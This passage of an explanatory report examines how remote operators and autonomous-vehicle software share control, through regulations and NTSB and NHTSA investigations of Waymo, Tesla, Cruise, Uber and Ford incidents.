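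The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. There is no working-hours rule for assistants, so a company whose operators only assist, as Aurora's do, could schedule 12-hour shifts without breaking that limit. The overview also reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so the rules do not stop Waymo from using operators in the Philippines.

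California requires some of the information that companies withheld from Markey. Before driverless testing or commercial service, a company must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must include the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and describe tests showing that the system copes with those delays. The company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty.

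The new reports to the DMV will not show how often operators help. They replace the disengagement reports and cover several measures, including *vehicle immobilisations*. A driverless vehicle counts as immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. This excludes a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the December 2025 power cut, fewer than 4% ended with people retrieving the car, so most of the stops would not appear in these reports.

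The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. When officials declare an area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. These time limits apply only to emergency services, so a car that signals for help with an ordinary blocked lane can still wait longer.

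Responsibility falls mainly on the company. A police officer who sees a vehicle break a traffic rule in autonomous mode can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, even if a remote assistant's bad advice contributed, because the vehicle is still driving itself. According to the California State Assembly, the notice carries no fixed penalty. However, the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas previously its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke the permit.

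### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also places the main duty on organisations. When a vehicle travels with nobody on board who is responsible for it, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must detect and deal with problems during the trip. "Operator" here means the licensed organisation, not the person at the desk. Much of the system depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

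Under the Act's definition of self-driving, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously while a person monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A vehicle can easily meet this definition if its operator only answers occasional questions. But Shi and colleagues conclude that an operator must watch continuously after telling a vehicle to enter an area that its own software would have avoided. If that operator is also ready to stop the vehicle at once, the vehicle might not count as self-driving in Britain for that part of the trip.

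Separate United Nations groups deal with traffic rules and vehicle standards. Shi and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom for the traffic-rules group used "remote management" as a common term for remote driving, monitoring and assistance. The UN regulation on automated driving systems falls under vehicle standards and covers the evidence a manufacturer needs for approval, including a safety case and a safety management system. Countries still decide through their own traffic laws who may drive or assist remotely. Such regulations take effect only in countries that apply them. The United States has its own federal vehicle standards, so the UN regulation would not by itself require the seven companies to disclose anything about their American operations.

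## What incident investigations show about human and agent error

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer from a remote operator and passed a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, has published a preliminary account, making this one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow the exchange between a car and its operator step by step.

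### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this order of events:

1. At about 7:55 am, a westbound bus stops in the right lane of an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights flash and its two stop arms extend.
2. An eastbound Waymo car with nobody on board is the first vehicle to stop for it.
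3. Three cars pass the bus in the other westbound lane.
4. The Waymo car sends an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passes the bus, this time heading east.
6. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
7. The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it follows.

The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, and there was no crash. The agent was right to stop, since Texas law requires it. It also had the authority to stay stopped, because Waymo's operators only advise.

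In November 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against announcing a root cause before then. But the known sequence of events already makes some explanations more plausible than others.

### Why the agent gave up a correct stop

Waymo had explained similar behaviour a month earlier, in a recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Its software is meant to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. In BDI terms, two goals conflicted and the agent pursued the wrong one. The same conflict could have caused the car to leave in January, but Waymo said it had finished correcting the software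 eight weeks earlier, and this time the car sent a request before it moved.

The other drivers may have contributed. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which does not establish that cause. If the agent does use other drivers' behaviour as evidence, each of the three illegal passes would have counted as evidence that the signals were off.

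The question was also badly worded because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?" would be clearer, especially if the operator could also answer "I can't tell". But better wording would not help an operator with a poor view. The NTSB has not published what the operator saw. The stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the Waymo car, but cars passing between the two could have hidden them, and a strobing light can be dark in a single video frame.

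The most important issue for designers is how much weight the agent gave to the operator's answer. Suppose the agent put the probability of active signals at 90% when it asked. Suppose also that operators wrongly say "no" in 2% of cases where the signals are active, and rightly say "no" in 98% of cases where they are not. A "no" then reduces the odds that the signals are active from 9:1 to about 0.18:1 (9 × 0.02/0.98), a probability of about 16%. That is far too high to justify driving past children when waiting would take perhaps a minute. For a "no" to bring the probability below 1 in 1,000, the agent's estimate before asking would have to be below about 5%.

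These figures are invented, and the agent may have been much less than 90% sure. But a car that has stopped for a school bus should require more than an operator's one-word answer before driving on. It could ask a second operator, or wait until its own cameras showed the stop arms folding in. If the operator's "No" replaced the agent's belief about the signals, it also disabled the agent's veto, as any false correction of a belief can.

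The operator who made the mistake was in Michigan, so moving every operator job to the United States would not have prevented it. Senator Markey had suggested that hostile actors might more easily seize control centres abroad, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, and his office objected to operators without US driving licences. One case cannot show whether Waymo's operators in the Philippines make more or fewer mistakes than those in Michigan.

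### Whether the software fix worked

The January incident was one of a series. NHTSA (2025) had opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request. It finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January.

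On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

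Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. If there were six violations a month for three months before the fix and three a month for seven school months after it, 21 of the 39 violations would have come after the fix. The fix would have halved the monthly rate without solving the problem. Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness, since the months after March include the summer holidays.

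The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Koopman explains that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta someone has to see the violation. He mentions a rough calculation that Waymo's cars break school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo told CBS News that its cars do better than humans (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Settling this would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a bus with its stop arms out.

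It is also unclear how many of these violations involved an operator, because the NTSB has described an operator's answer only for 12 January. The others may have been purely software errors.

### Collisions during remote driving

In Austin, the agent drove with advice from the operator. Tesla also lets its operators drive as a last resort, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists five collisions from crash data that NHTSA released in September 2026. None of the cars was carrying a passenger.

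| Date and place | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph (13 km/h) | The car would not move forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph (14 km/h) | The safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation. The operator hit a construction barricade. |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph (3 km/h) | The car had stopped on a dead-end road. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. |
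| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator hit the SUV. |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | The operator was driving between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. |

In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, Noah Goodall says the two earliest collisions raise questions about what operators can see and how long the delay is. Tesla has disclosed neither. If the delay is half a second, a car at 9 mph travels 2 metres before the operator sees the effect of a command, while a car at 0.4 mph travels only 9 centimetres. Delay could have contributed a good deal to the barricade collision. The Dallas collision looks more like a misjudged gap, although 9 centimetres could matter if the gap was very tight.

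The reports are less clear about who was in control. In the Houston report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Tesla listed the driver as "Remote" but also recorded the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged". It is unclear from the narrative whether the car's own collision avoidance was active or could have overruled the operator. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that Tesla had not marked a remote operator in two of the five reports, so a search by driver type would miss them.

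Crash reports cannot show how often remote interventions fail, because companies do not file them for interventions that go well. Every remote intervention in a crash report therefore ended in a collision, as Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) observes. Calculating a rate would require the number of times operators drove, or how far, and Tesla told Markey that such information would reveal trade secrets, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Five collisions in 500 sessions would be 1%, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. The fleet's mileage cannot be used instead, because operators drove only an unknown fraction of the nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's driverless cars had covered by the end of September.

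Motorhead also compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include no case of an operator driving. Those companies' operators only advise, so the reports can't be used to judge how well they would drive. Tesla's operators also tend to take over in difficult situations. In four of the five Tesla reports, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over.

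### What an operator does after a crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. Video that investigators reviewed for the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) shows that she got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and an SUV in front, rather than running out from behind a double-parked SUV, as early reports said. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo says it had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

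A remote operator could hardly have prevented this. A person needs about a second to notice a child and react, and at 17 mph the car travels 7.6 metres in that time. Any network delay would add to that distance. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane. An operator in Novi became involved afterwards, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

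It matters that the car in the Santa Monica crash did not move by itself before anyone had checked on the girl. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but after a collision somebody first has to find out where the injured person is. NHTSA's inquiry into the Santa Monica crash covers Waymo's response after the impact as well as the car's behaviour near schools.

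Remote help can also come too late. Around 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer could do this only because the car still had manual controls.

### Operators on board

The best-known death involving an automated test vehicle happened even though the operator was on board and needed no network connection. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

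| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The agent detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it ignores her earlier movement when it predicts her path. |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises that a collision is coming. By design, it then waits one second before responding, in case of a false alarm. |
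| 0.2 seconds | It sounds an alert and begins to slow down. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. She had authority to brake at any time, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

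The NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one a few months before the crash, and it switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The design therefore relied on one person's attention, which the vigilance studies suggest was unwise.

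The agent had tracked an object it could not identify for more than four seconds without alerting the operator. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have come when the car was about 100 metres away. However, an operator would soon learn to ignore an agent that sounded an alarm for every uncertain detection. A less intrusive signal, such as marking the object on a display, would have annoyed her less but would not have helped while she was looking at her phone.

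The NTSB has since investigated crashes involving ordinary drivers using Level 2 systems. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using its hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA reported in 2025 that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to distant stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for false detections. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it makes the system harder to predict. A driver who has seen the car slow down for moving traffic hundreds of times could easily expect it to do the same for a stopped car. The test-track drivers who hit an object while looking at it seem to have made a similar assumption.

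More recent cases are harder to reconstruct. Condon (2026) reports that NHTSA began a special investigation in June 2026 after a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a house near Houston at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths using partly redacted federal records. Software listed as "engaged" in such records may not have been driving at the moment of impact, because the reporting rules cover systems that were active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

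### Which property failed

The table compares the cases by the teaming property that seems to have mattered most. The investigators did not use these categories.

| Case | What the agent had detected or done | What the operator knew | Who had the last word | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, Austin | Stopped correctly, then asked about the signals | Not published | Agent | Directability: one wrong word ended a correct stop |
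| Remote driving, Tesla | Usually stopped or stuck | What the cameras showed | Apparently the operator | Observability of the surroundings |
| Test car, Tempe | Detected an object but could not classify it | Nothing from the agent until 0.2 seconds before impact | Operator | Observability of the agent |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio | Did not respond to a stationary car | Probably that the system usually kept its distance | Driver | Predictability |

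More directability would not have helped in Austin, where the operator already had too much influence over a car that was behaving correctly. In Tempe, the operator could have taken control at any moment, but the agent did not alert her that she needed to, and she did not see it herself. Santa Monica is not in the table because nothing published so far suggests that poor teamwork caused the crash.

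### What selected failures cannot show

Investigators study events that went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often operators prevent harm. For example, when an operator correctly tells a car to keep waiting for a school bus, there is no citation or crash report to investigate.

Suppose Waymo's cars ask operators about 10,000 school buses with active signals, always follow the answer, and get a wrong one 0.2% of the time. The cars will illegally pass 20 buses. If the agents alone would have passed 500, the operators have prevented 480 violations. If the agents alone would have passed only 5, the operators have caused 15 extra. In both cases the public sees 20 violations, and nearly all of them resemble the Austin case, with an operator overruling an agent that was right. This is true in the first case because the agents alone are right about 95% of the buses, so most of the operators'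 mistakes fall on those.

Larger collections of crashes do not solve this problem. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes with no safety driver on board rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Driverless cars were covering far more miles by then, so the increase does not show that removing the safety driver made them more dangerous. The analysis separates crashes with and without a safety driver but has no category for remote operators. It would not have included the school-bus incident in Austin, which did not involve a crash.

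A company could measure its operators' effect by randomly sampling ordinary requests, replaying each one in simulation without the operator's answer, and asking independent reviewers to judge both outcomes.
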